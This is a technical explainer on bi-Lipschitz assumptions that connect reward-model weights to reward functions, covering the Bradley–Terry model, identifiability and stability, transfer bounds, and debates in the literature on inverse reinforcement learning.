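# Bi-Lipschitz assumptions linking reward functions to their parameters

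## What does it mean for a reward function to be bi-Lipschitz in its weights?

A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Most reward functions in machine learning are determined by a list of adjustable weights w, and the function with weights w is written R_w. Under a bi-Lipschitz assumption, the distance between two weight vectors is at most a constant times the distance between the reward functions they produce, and vice versa. The first bound is mostly the one of practical interest, because it implies that anyone who has learned nearly the right rewards has also learned nearly the right weights.

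The weights usually come from human judgements. Developers of a language model show people two responses to the same prompt, record which response they prefer, and fit a reward model to the record. A reward model is a reward function learned in this way, and it is usually a neural network. Fitting one requires some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response x to response x' at

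σ(R_w(x) − R_w(x')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function.

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

### The definition

Stating the inequality requires first choosing a set W of weight vectors and a distance D between reward functions. Here, D is the root-mean-square difference between two reward functions over a stated distribution of outcomes. For example, if there are two equally likely outcomes, and two reward functions differ by 3 on one and by 4 on the other, then D = √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5. The distance between weight vectors, ‖w − w'‖, is Euclidean.

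The family R_w is bi-Lipschitz in its weights if there are constants m and M, with 0 < m ≤ M, such that for all w and w' in W

m‖w − w'‖ ≤ D(R_w, R_w') ≤ M‖w − w'‖.

The right-hand inequality is ordinary Lipschitz continuity, which prevents a tiny change in the weights from changing the rewards a great deal. The family R_w(x) = √w · x, with w between 0 and 1 and x equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, violates it. Moving w from 0 to 0.0001 changes the rewards by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in w, and this ratio grows without limit as the step from 0 gets smaller.

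Theorists often assume this upper bound, frequently without the lower one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) caps the size of a nonlinear reward's gradient with respect to its weights, which amounts to choosing an M, but sets no lower bound. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on inferring rewards from demonstrated behaviour, also assumes that the reward is Lipschitz in its parameters. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), on the same kind of problem, makes this assumption too but adds a condition more like the lower bound: a small change in the estimated long-run value of actions may cause only a proportionally small change in the best-fitting reward weights.

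The left-hand inequality, also called inverse Lipschitz, rules out large changes in the weights that barely change the rewards. It is much harder to satisfy than the right-hand inequality. It fails if any two different weight vectors give the same reward function, because D would be zero while m‖w − w'‖ would not. Neural networks have many such pairs, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

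### What the ratio measures, and why W and D matter

Suppose m = 2 and M = 4, and two reward functions are 0.2 apart. Their weight vectors are then between 0.2/4 = 0.05 and 0.2/2 = 0.1 apart. The ratio M/m, here 2, is the factor of uncertainty in estimating one distance from the other. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*, call this ratio the distortion, using the largest m and the smallest M that work. It equals 1 only when the map multiplies all distances by the same factor, and they set it to infinity when no positive m works.

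The ratio M/m is more informative than either constant alone. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies m and M by 10, but it leaves M/m unchanged and reveals nothing new about the weights. This matters for definitions that use only one constant. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/κ and κ as the two bounds. In that notation, the example above needs κ = 4 before the rescaling and κ = 40 after it, although M/m is 2 in both cases.

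The constants m and M are defined only once W and D are specified. For example, a reward model for three responses could have one weight per response, equal to that response's reward. If W contains every possible weight vector and D is the root-mean-square difference in reward over the three responses, each equally likely, then D = ‖w − w'‖/√3, so m = M = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 and their ratio is 1.

Now let D measure disagreement about *differences* in reward between pairs of responses, because comparisons depend only on those differences. The weight vectors (−1, 0, 1) and (9, 10, 11) are about 17.3 apart, yet they agree on every difference, so D = 0 and no positive m satisfies the lower bound. The same model that was the best possible case under the previous D therefore fails to be bi-Lipschitz under this one.

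Restricting W to weight vectors whose entries sum to zero fixes this. It excludes (9, 10, 11), and the new D then equals ‖w − w'‖ exactly. For example, the pairwise differences for (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are off by 1, 1 and 2, so the mean square is 2, which is also the squared weight distance. Zhu and colleagues impose this zero-sum restriction, together with a cap on the length of w, to make the true weights identifiable. So if a paper calls its reward "bi-Lipschitz in the parameters" without specifying both the set and the distance, no one can check the assumption.

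### Identifiability is weaker than the lower bound

A family of reward functions is identifiable on W if no two different weight vectors in W give the same function. The lower bound implies identifiability, but the converse fails, even for families with only one weight.

Let R_w(x) = w³x, with w between −1 and 1 and x equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance. Different numbers have different cubes, so different weights always give different rewards. The reward distance is |w³ − w'³|. The upper bound holds with M = 3, since the slope of w³ never exceeds 3 on this interval. For the lower bound, compare various weights with w' = 0:

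| w | Weight distance from 0 | Reward distance from R_0 | Reward distance ÷ weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The last column equals w², which approaches zero as w does. For any positive m, a small enough w therefore violates the lower bound, even though the family is identifiable.

Distinguishing w = 0.1 from w = 0 takes far more data in this family than in the linear family R_w(x) = wx. Suppose people compare x = 1 with x = −1. If w = 0.1, the reward difference is 0.002 and the Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of 0.5005, against 0.5 if w = 0. It takes about a million comparisons for the standard error of the observed frequency to shrink to the size of that gap. In the linear family, the two probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.5, so it takes only about a hundred.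 Both families are identifiable, so unlimited data would recover the right weight in either, but any realistic amount would do so only in the linear family.

Identifiability does give a lower bound on the distance ratio for weights that are at least a fixed distance apart. Zhan and colleagues prove a general version: a continuous map on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded one) is one-to-one if and only if, for every separation δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that any two points at least δ apart have a distance ratio above ε. But ε may depend on δ, while the bi-Lipschitz condition requires a single positive lower bound for all separations. The cubic family has no such bound. Its smallest ratio at separation δ is δ²/4, which occurs at the weights δ/2 and −δ/2. This is 0.0025 for weights 0.1 apart and 0.000025 for weights 0.01 apart.

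This stronger requirement is called stability, and it means that small errors in the rewards produce only small errors in the weights. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) defines "inverse stability" with an exponent α, so that the weight distance is at most a constant s times the reward distance raised to the power α. (This definition also allows a switch to other weights that give the same function.) For an identifiable family, the lower bound is the case α = 1, with s = 1/m. The cubic family satisfies the weaker condition with α = 1/3 and s ≈ 1.6. This still bounds the error in the weight, but making the weight ten times more accurate can require making the reward a thousand times more accurate.

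For some families, identifiability implies stability. Linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, are one example. Another is phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from the intensities of its measurements. According to *Phasebook* (2025), a survey of open problems in that field, the measurement map is bi-Lipschitz whenever it is one-to-one, but for most measurement matrices nobody has an explicit bound on the constant. Without a bound, m might be as small as 10⁻⁹, which would make the stability guarantee of little use.

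Work on reward learning sometimes makes the two assumptions separately. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first assume that the true weights are the unique best fit to the data, which they concede is "rather strong". Uniqueness alone gives no error bound, so they also assume that the log-probability of each human action curves downward in the weights at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the error in the assumed model of human behaviour, a factor of 200 if c = 0.01.

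### Lipschitz in the weights and Lipschitz in the input

The phrase "Lipschitz reward" more often means that a reward function is Lipschitz in its *input* than in its weights. For fixed weights w, similar outcomes get similar scores: |R_w(x) − R_w(x')| ≤ L‖x − x'‖. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes, similarly, that the reward changes by at most λ times the change in the action. This assumption compares one reward function's values at two actions and doesn't involve a second weight vector.

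Neither property implies the other. The cubic family R_w(x) = w³x is Lipschitz in its input, since it changes by at most 1 for each unit of x, but its lower bound in the weights fails. Conversely, let R_w(x) be w when x ≥ 0 and −w when x < 0. This reward jumps by 2w as x crosses zero, so it is not Lipschitz in the input unless w = 0. But D = |w − w'| exactly, so the family is bi-Lipschitz in its weights with both constants equal to 1.

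The distinction matters when reading experiments. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, alters the inputs of reward models in ways that preserve their meaning or their ranking, and finds that leading models lose much of their accuracy and can reverse a preference when a few words change. Training a model to score paraphrases alike cut the drop in accuracy by roughly half on one difficult set of chat questions. These results are good evidence about smoothness in the input but not about m, because the experiments did not test whether very different weights could produce the same scores.

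### Global and local versions

The definition above is global, so the same m and M must work for every pair in W. The local version at a weight vector w₀ requires the bounds to hold only for pairs within some radius of w₀. In the cubic family, take w₀ = 0.8 and a radius of 0.1. The slope of w³ ranges from 1.47 to 2.43 between 0.7 and 0.9, so the bounds hold with m = 1.47 and M = 2.43. The local version holds near every weight except zero, where it fails at any radius. If W is restricted to the interval from 0.5 to 1, the global definition holds with m = 0.75, M = 3 and a ratio of 4.

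A family can also pass the local test everywhere and still have a large global ratio M/m. Let the outcome have two independent features x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let R_w(x) = x₁ cos w + x₂ sin w for w between 0 and 6.28. As w increases, the reward function moves around a circle at constant speed, and near any given weight D is almost exactly |w − w'|. But because 6.28 is just short of a full turn, the weights 0 and 6.28 give reward functions only about 0.003 apart. The best global m is therefore about 0.0005, and M/m is close to 2,000.

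The example shows that checking derivatives can miss a violation of the assumption. Zhan and colleagues have a theorem that a smooth map with a smooth inverse is κ-bi-Lipschitz exactly when its derivative stretches every small step by a factor between 1/κ and κ. That test suits distances measured along the curved image of the map. The two rewards in the example are 6.28 apart along the circle, but the root-mean-square distance D is measured straight across the gap between them.

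An intermediate version, between the local and global ones, fixes one weight vector, say the true one w₀, and lets the other range over all of W. This is often enough for proofs about learning, which compare a learned weight vector with the true one. A local bound at w₀ extends to all of W if the family is identifiable and continuous and W is compact, because the local bound applies near w₀ and the reward distance from R_(w₀) has a positive minimum farther away. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses the same two-step argument for a related quantity, how fast a training loss grows as the learned value function moves away from the true one.

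For the cubic family, the argument gives m = ¾w₀² over the whole interval from −1 to 1, although the fully global version fails there. This makes m equal to 0.1875 at w₀ = 0.5 and 0.0075 at w₀ = 0.1. At w₀ = 0, m is zero and there is no guarantee, so the guarantee depends on the weight that the learner is trying to find.

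## Why would a proof need to turn reward distance into parameter distance?

Training can show that a reward model predicts people's choices well on comparisons like those in its data. Many theorems need the stronger conclusion that the learned weights are close to the true ones, usually because the model will later use the same weights to score responses unlike those in the data.

To reach that conclusion, a proof divides the error in predicted probabilities by the smallest slope of the sigmoid, which bounds the error in reward differences. It then divides that bound by m to bound the error in weights. Both divisors can be very small, so a model that predicts choices almost perfectly may still have weights that are far off.

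### From choices to reward differences

A typical proof begins by bounding the error in the predicted probabilities. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves such a bound. Suppose the true weight vector is one of N candidates, and the learner picks the candidate that makes n recorded choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean-square error in the predicted probabilities is at most a constant times log(N/δ)/n. For 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, 100,000 choices and a constant of 1, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.01.

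If a privacy mechanism flips 27% of the labels at random, the bound on the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of 2.2. If an adversary controls 1% of the labels instead, the error can stay around 0.01 no matter how many comparisons the learner collects.

The next step uses the slope of the sigmoid, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). The slope peaks at 1/4, when two responses have equal rewards, and falls to about 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4. By the mean value theorem, the error in a probability equals the error in the reward difference times the slope somewhere between the true and learned differences. If both differences lie in [−4, 4], a probability error of 0.01 therefore allows a reward-difference error of at most 0.01/0.0177 ≈ 0.57. For differences in [−R, R], Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and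 Online RLHF/DPO*, put the ratio of probability error to reward-difference error between 1/(3 + e^R) and 1/4. Because of the e^R, the conversion gets worse very quickly as R grows:

| Largest reward difference R | Smallest slope | Reward-difference error allowed by a probability error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.000335 | 30 |

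The last row is useless, since two numbers between −8 and 8 can't be 30 apart. The other rows somewhat overstate the error, because the slope rises as the difference moves away from the edge of the range. For R = 4, the worst case is a true difference of 4, which gives a 98.2% preference, when the model predicts 97.2%. That prediction corresponds to a difference of 3.55, so the actual error is 0.45. Near 50%, the same error of one percentage point changes the difference by only 0.04.

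Without a cap on rewards, close preference probabilities can correspond to reward differences that are arbitrarily far apart. For example, probabilities of 99.5% and 99.999% differ by less than 0.005, but they correspond to reward differences of 5.3 and 11.5. This is why theorems about preference learning nearly always assume bounded rewards.

Large reward differences are common in practice, for example on questions with only one correct answer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential data requirements of earlier algorithms to this division by the slope, and reduces them by changing which responses people compare. Suppose the best response is worth 3 more than the current one. Against an opponent worth 5 less than the current response, the best response wins 99.97% of the time and the current one 99.33%,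 a difference that is hard to detect. Against an opponent equal to the current response, they win 95% and 50% of the time. The algorithm therefore keeps updating the policy that supplies the opponents, and its data requirement grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. The guarantee covers how much reward the final policy gives up, but not the error in the weights.

### From reward differences to weights

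The bound on reward-difference errors holds for each compared pair, so it also holds for their root-mean-square. If D is that root-mean-square and the family satisfies the lower bound for this D, then

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ D/m ≤ (probability error)/(s·m),

where ŵ is the learned weight vector, w* is the true one and s is the smallest slope. With a probability error of 0.01 and s = 0.0177, the weights are within 0.57 of the truth if m = 1, but only within 5.7 if m = 0.1.

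The value of m has a larger effect on the amount of data needed, because the probability error shrinks only as 1/√n. In the example with 1,000 candidates, bringing the weights within 0.1 of the truth takes about 3 million comparisons if m = 1 and about 300 million if m = 0.1.

Raising one of the two divisors can also lower the other. Take a single weight w = 4 and comparisons with a reward difference of wx. If x = 1, the slope is 0.0177 and m = 1, for a product of 0.0177. Closer comparisons with x = 0.25 raise the slope to 0.197 but lower m to 0.25, for a product of 0.049. The closer comparisons are better here, but only by a factor of 2.8, because the smaller m offsets part of the 11-fold increase in slope.

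Some proofs don't divide by m. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) measures the error in a reward model's weights with a semi-norm built from the covariance of reward gradients, which counts an error only to the extent that it changes rewards on the data. Zhu and colleagues do the same for linear rewards with d weights, and show that the error in their semi-norm is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This doesn't require a lower bound, but a proof does need one when it must limit the error in every direction, for example because the weights are the answer someone wants, or because the proof builds a confidence set of bounded size around them. Transfer is the most important such case.

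### Transfer to a different distribution

Suppose a reward model's error is small on the training distribution and its developers deploy it on another one. If the lower bound holds in training with constant m_train, and the upper bound holds in deployment with constant M_deploy, then

D_deploy(R_ŵ, R_w*) ≤ M_deploy‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ (M_deploy/m_train) · D_train(R_ŵ, R_w*).

With m_train = 0.1, M_deploy = 1.4 and a training error of 0.05, the weights are at most 0.5 from the true weights, so the deployment error is at most 0.7.

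As an example with these constants, let R_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures a response's accuracy and x₂ its length, both relative to the average. In training, x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0.1 or −0.1, independently and with equal chance. If the learned weights are off by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the training error is √(Δ₁² + 0.01Δ₂²). Lengths vary much more in deployment, where x₂ is 1.4 or −1.4, so the error there is √(Δ₁² + 1.96Δ₂²).

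An error of 0.5 in w₂ alone gives a training error of 0.05 and a deployment error of 0.7, which equals the bound. An error of 0.05 in w₁ alone gives the same training error but a deployment error of only 0.05. Because the training error is the same in both cases, the guarantee has to allow for the worse one. If all training responses had the same length, m_train would be zero and w₂ could take any value without changing the training error, so even a training error of zero would not limit the deployment error.

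The argument also assumes that some w* in W gives the true reward exactly. Suppose people also care slightly about a third feature, so the true reward includes 0.05x₃. If x₃ is 1 or −1 in training and 20 or −20 in deployment, a model with the right w₁ and w₂ but no x₃ term has an error of 0.05 in training and 1 in deployment, which is above the supposed maximum of 0.7.

Optimisation against a reward model can cause this kind of shift by itself, because it favours responses with high learned rewards, including ones that were rare in training. Zhu and colleagues construct problems with linear rewards and prove that, for every n above 1, always choosing the response with the highest learned reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, even though the error in their semi-norm shrinks to zero as n grows. They remedy this by choosing pessimistically, marking down responses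 that the data cover poorly.

The lower bound is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network changes the weights but not the rewards, so it does no harm in deployment. Transfer only requires that weight changes that have little effect in training also have little effect in deployment, and some guarantees establish this without involving the weights.

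*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) contains a related result for predictors that take the inner product of two learned embeddings, one for each part of the input. Training covers three of the four combinations of two groups of first parts and two groups of second parts. The mean-square error on the unseen combination is at most 64(M/σ)⁴ times a bound on the training error, where M limits the size of the true embeddings and σ measures how fully the training data span them. If M/σ = 2, the mean-square error can grow by a factor of 1,024, and its square root by a factor of 32. As in the bound for rewards, the growth in error depends on the ratio of an upper constant to a lower one, but here that ratio is raised to the fourth power.

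### Measuring reward error in the weights

Hong and colleagues measure error in the weights from the start because the learned reward may be used in new environments. They study a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations by finding the weights that make a person's actions most probable under an assumed model of human behaviour. A learner that only had to act in the same environment could copy the person. Learning a reward is useful when the dynamics or starting points differ, but nobody knows in advance which environments will come up, and some would greatly amplify a small disagreement between the learned and true rewards. Hong and colleagues therefore bound ‖ŵ − w*‖² rather than performance, and ask how large it gets when the assumed model is slightly wrong. They measure how wrong the model is by its KL divergence from the person's true behaviour, which is the average log-ratio of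 the probabilities that the two give to the person's actions.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred weights. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, they construct a person whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every state and for every weight vector. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, but the true weights w* are far from the inferred ones. The person's behaviour differs from the model only at w*, and only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions.

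They illustrate this with a single choice of an action a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^w(1 − a)^(1−w), so a weight near 0 favours low actions and a weight near 1 favours high ones. Suppose the learner sees one action, very close to 1, and infers a weight near 1. But a person with a weight below 0.001 might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around that action. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01, yet the inferred weight is wrong by almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

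The theorem as stated puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance in W. This factor is too large. If W is the interval from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true weight is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25. The triangle inequality supports a factor of a quarter, which is still a very large error for an arbitrarily small ε.

A positive m would not prevent this failure. In the example, the learned reward is roughly a and the true one roughly 1 − a, so the rewards are far apart as well. The failure occurs in the step from behaviour to rewards, before the lower bound is applied.

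#### Strong log-concavity and the 2/c bound

Hong and colleagues rule out such cases with the curvature assumption introduced earlier, which has minimum rate c and which they call strong log-concavity. They derive the 2/c bound from it in Theorem 3. If c = 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.001, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, so the weights are typically within about 0.45 of their true values.

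The proof is short when data is unlimited. Let ℓ(w) be the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions when its weights are w. The learner picks the ŵ that minimises ℓ, so by strong log-concavity ℓ(w*) − ℓ(ŵ) is at least (c/2)‖ŵ − w*‖². No model can bring ℓ below the entropy of the person's behaviour, and ℓ(w*) equals that entropy plus the KL divergence, so ℓ(w*) − ℓ(ŵ) is at most the KL divergence. Therefore (c/2)‖ŵ − w*‖² is also at most the KL divergence. The bound has no term for sampling error because Hong and colleagues define w* as the best fit to the recorded data under the correct human model.

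For a choice between two responses and a model with one weight, strong log-concavity is a stronger assumption than the lower bound on reward distance. It makes the KL divergence between the choice probabilities at w and w' at least (c/2)|w − w'|². That divergence is also at most one eighth of the squared change in the reward difference, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Together, these inequalities give the lower bound with m = 2√c, or 0.2 if c = 0.01.

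The converse is false, because the lower bound can hold even when the log-likelihood is not concave in the parameter. For example, if the reward difference is w², with w between 0.1 and 1, the lower bound holds with m = 0.2, but log σ(w²) is convex near w = 0.1.

In a linear model with one weight, c is the smallest slope s times m², so it combines both divisions in the chain. With s = 0.0177 and m = 0.1, c is about 0.00018 and 2/c is about 11,000.

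With more than one weight, the assumption as stated is too strong for pairwise comparisons. It has to hold in each state separately, but a choice between two responses depends on just one reward difference, so there are always different weight vectors that give the same difference. The short proof above needs only the average over states to be strongly log-concave, which is much more reasonable.

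Neither strong log-concavity nor the lower bound limits how fast rewards change with the weights. Hong and colleagues concede that "rewards may not be smooth in their parameters", and without an upper bound, a small error in the weights can mean a large error in the rewards. If M_deploy = 1.4, a weight error of 0.1 gives a deployment error of at most 0.14, but without such an M the deployment error has no guaranteed limit.

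They also give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails without any strange quirks. On a 3-by-3 grid, a person in the centre cell goes up with probability proportional to e^max(w, 10−w). If the only alternative is worth 6, going up is the best move when w is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The probability of going up is 98% at w = 0, 27% at w = 5 and 98% again at w = 10. Its logarithm also falls and then rises, which a concave function can't do. The weights 0 and 10 produce identical behaviour in that cell, so observing the person there would never distinguish them.

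#### The experiments

Hong and colleagues then test whether ordinary human biases cause large errors in the weights. Their first experiments use three layouts of an 8-by-4 grid, where reaching the goal is worth w = 3, a safer waypoint is worth 1 and lava is worth 0. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The simulated people either underestimate this risk or care too little about later rewards. The learner assumes neither bias and searches 64 values of w between 1 and 4. Small divergences between the true and assumed behaviour led to small errors in w, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

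Their other experiments use Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown weight is the pad's horizontal position, between 0 and 1, and the learner searches 32 values. The results were similar for the simulated players, who either misjudged the strength of the engines or had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. As the model got closer to the policy, the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position fell.

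These results are encouraging about natural biases. But each experiment has only one unknown weight, so none can reproduce the accuracy-and-length example, where the data determine one weight well and another poorly.

The theory doesn't explain the good results either. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence caused by a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and γ the discount factor. For the grid, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, a mistake of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, but the divergence in such a problem can't exceed about 151.

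### Later objections

Skalse and Abate (2024) reply directly to Hong and colleagues in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and are much more pessimistic. They argue that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, that strong log-concavity is "rather opaque", and that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of reward error. For example, the rewards R and 100R can be far apart even though they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

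Skalse and Abate raise this last objection against distances between reward functions, whereas Hong and colleagues measure distances between weight vectors. The objection also applies to weight vectors when the two distances are comparable, which is what a bi-Lipschitz assumption means. It is much weaker if W fixes the scale of the reward, for example by allowing only weight vectors of length 1 for a linear reward, because W then can't contain weights for both R and 100R.

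Instead of log-concavity, Skalse and Abate use a condition they call ε/δ-separating, which requires any two rewards more than ε apart to produce policies more than δ apart. They prove that a model of behaviour has this property exactly when changing the observed policy by up to δ never causes a reward error above ε. The condition resembles the lower bound at a single scale, but it links rewards to behaviour, while the lower bound links weights to rewards.

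They then show that if the distance between rewards runs from 0 to 1 and ignores their scale, no continuous model of behaviour is separating for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. Suppose a person chooses between two actions with rewards of 0.001 and 0, and picks the better one with probability σ(0.001), or 50.025%. Swapping the rewards reverses the ranking, so the scale-free distance is 1, but it changes the choice probabilities by only 0.0005. Smaller rewards make this change arbitrarily small. Under the root-mean-square distance D, however, the two reward functions are 0.001 apart, so the example is harmless.

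The two papers also reach seemingly contradictory results about discounting because they allow different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues derive a weight error proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in that factor can produce a very large reward error.

If the discount factor is 0.98, adding 0.98Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s' does not change anyone's behaviour, for any function Φ. A learner that assumes 0.98 may therefore return a reward that includes this term. If the true factor is 0.97, only 0.97Φ(s') − Φ(s) would be harmless, and the remaining 0.01Φ(s') is an error. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the learned reward for entering that state is too high by 10. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming a unique best fit, which excludes such terms. Skalse and Abate allow every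 reward function, but they acknowledge that a suitable restriction might avoid their result, provided that the true reward still satisfies the restriction.

Restricting the rewards can also break a Lipschitz guarantee. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that similar problems have similar sets of rewards consistent with a person's behaviour, in a Lipschitz sense, if rewards only have to lie between −1 and 1. This can fail if rewards must also depend only on the state.

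Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to transfer. Under the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity that remains after perfect observation is harmless if the learner uses the reward only in the environment where it inferred it, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment. The same problem arises in the length example when m_train = 0, because the data leave part of the reward undetermined and that part matters in the new setting.

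### Names for the assumption

The bi-Lipschitz assumption on reward weights doesn't seem to have a standard name or a founding paper. The closest established term is "inverse stability", which Berner and colleagues credit to *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018). That paper concerns neural networks in general, not reward models, and proves that network weights lack the property.

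In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate use "bilipschitz" to describe two measures of the distance between reward functions, each within a constant factor of the other. This usage doesn't involve weights. Papers on reward learning more often obtain a lower bound indirectly, from strong log-concavity or from a condition on the covariance of the features.

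## Which distance between rewards should the assumption use?

The choice of distance between rewards matters, because the example with one weight per response satisfied the assumption under one distance and violated it under another. The main options are the largest difference over all inputs, the root-mean-square difference over a distribution, and distances that are zero whenever two rewards lead to the same behaviour. A proof needs a distance that its data can make small. The set W then cannot contain two different choices of weights whose rewards are at distance zero.

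### Largest difference and root-mean-square difference

Let x be the length of a response, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Let R_w(x) = max(0, w − x), which rewards responses shorter than a limit w between 0 and 1. The largest difference between R_w and R_w' is |w − w'|, which occurs at x = 0. If we use this largest difference as the distance between rewards, the family is bi-Lipschitz with m = M = 1.

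The lower bound fails under the root-mean-square distance. The limits w and 0 give different rewards only to responses shorter than w, so the distance between the rewards is √(w³/3). This is 0.003 for w = 0.03, a tenth of the weight distance, and 0.000003 for w = 0.0003, a hundredth of the weight distance. The ratio of the reward distance to the weight distance approaches zero as w shrinks.

The root-mean-square difference never exceeds the largest difference, so any m that works for the root-mean-square distance also works for the largest difference. If there are finitely many outcomes and some m works for the largest difference, then some m also works for the root-mean-square distance, but it may be smaller by a factor of √p, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome. If p is one in a million, m may be 1,000 times smaller.

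The assumption should place its lower bound on the root-mean-square difference, because the data in a typical proof limit only the root-mean-square error. A lower bound on the largest difference is easier to satisfy, but it can't be combined with that error. In the length example, a root-mean-square error of 0.003 is compatible with a weight error of 0.03. Dividing 0.003 by m = 1, the constant for the largest difference, would wrongly give a weight error of at most 0.003.

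The largest difference is more useful than the root-mean-square difference for bounding the error in a policy's value. If no reward is off by more than 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the error in any policy's total discounted reward is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A small root-mean-square error doesn't guarantee this, because the policy may keep visiting outcomes that are rare in the distribution used to compute the average.

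### Adding a constant for each prompt

People usually compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward then leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, no other change to the reward preserves these probabilities, because *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores that reproduce the log-odds of every comparison are unique up to an additive constant. Such scores exist only if the log-odds are consistent. For example, if A beats B by 1 in log-odds and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2.

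Suppose R_w = w₁ × (accuracy of the response) + w₂ × (difficulty of the prompt). The difficulty term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 5 apart, but the distance between their reward differences is zero. Fixing w₂ = 0 solves this problem. If a model has no separate weight for the prompt, we can instead subtract the average reward of some reference responses to each prompt, or set the reward of one reference response per prompt to zero.

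This repair is harmless only if nobody compares rewards across prompts. Suppose two responses to prompt A score 3 and 2, two responses to prompt B score 1 and 0, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses as training data. Both come from prompt A. Adding 2.5 to prompt B's scores preserves the ranking within each prompt, but the developer would now keep one response from each.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much fixing the offset worsens this kind of selection. They took responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, scored them with six reward models, and kept the top 30%. The responses selected by the original scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the mean score of separately generated reference responses lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33. The two largest drops were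 for models trained on pairwise preferences, so their offsets carried useful information even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine them.

Ratings can determine the offset directly. In one experiment, adding a training term that matched each prompt's mean score to its mean rating raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 over an otherwise matched model. The model without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3%. For selection across prompts, D should therefore include differences in absolute scores and W should keep the offset.

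### Multiplying by a positive number

For a linear reward, the weights w = (1, 0) and w' = (2, 0) give the same ranking of all responses and of all policies. A distance between rewards that depends only on the ranking is therefore zero, even though the weights are 1 apart.

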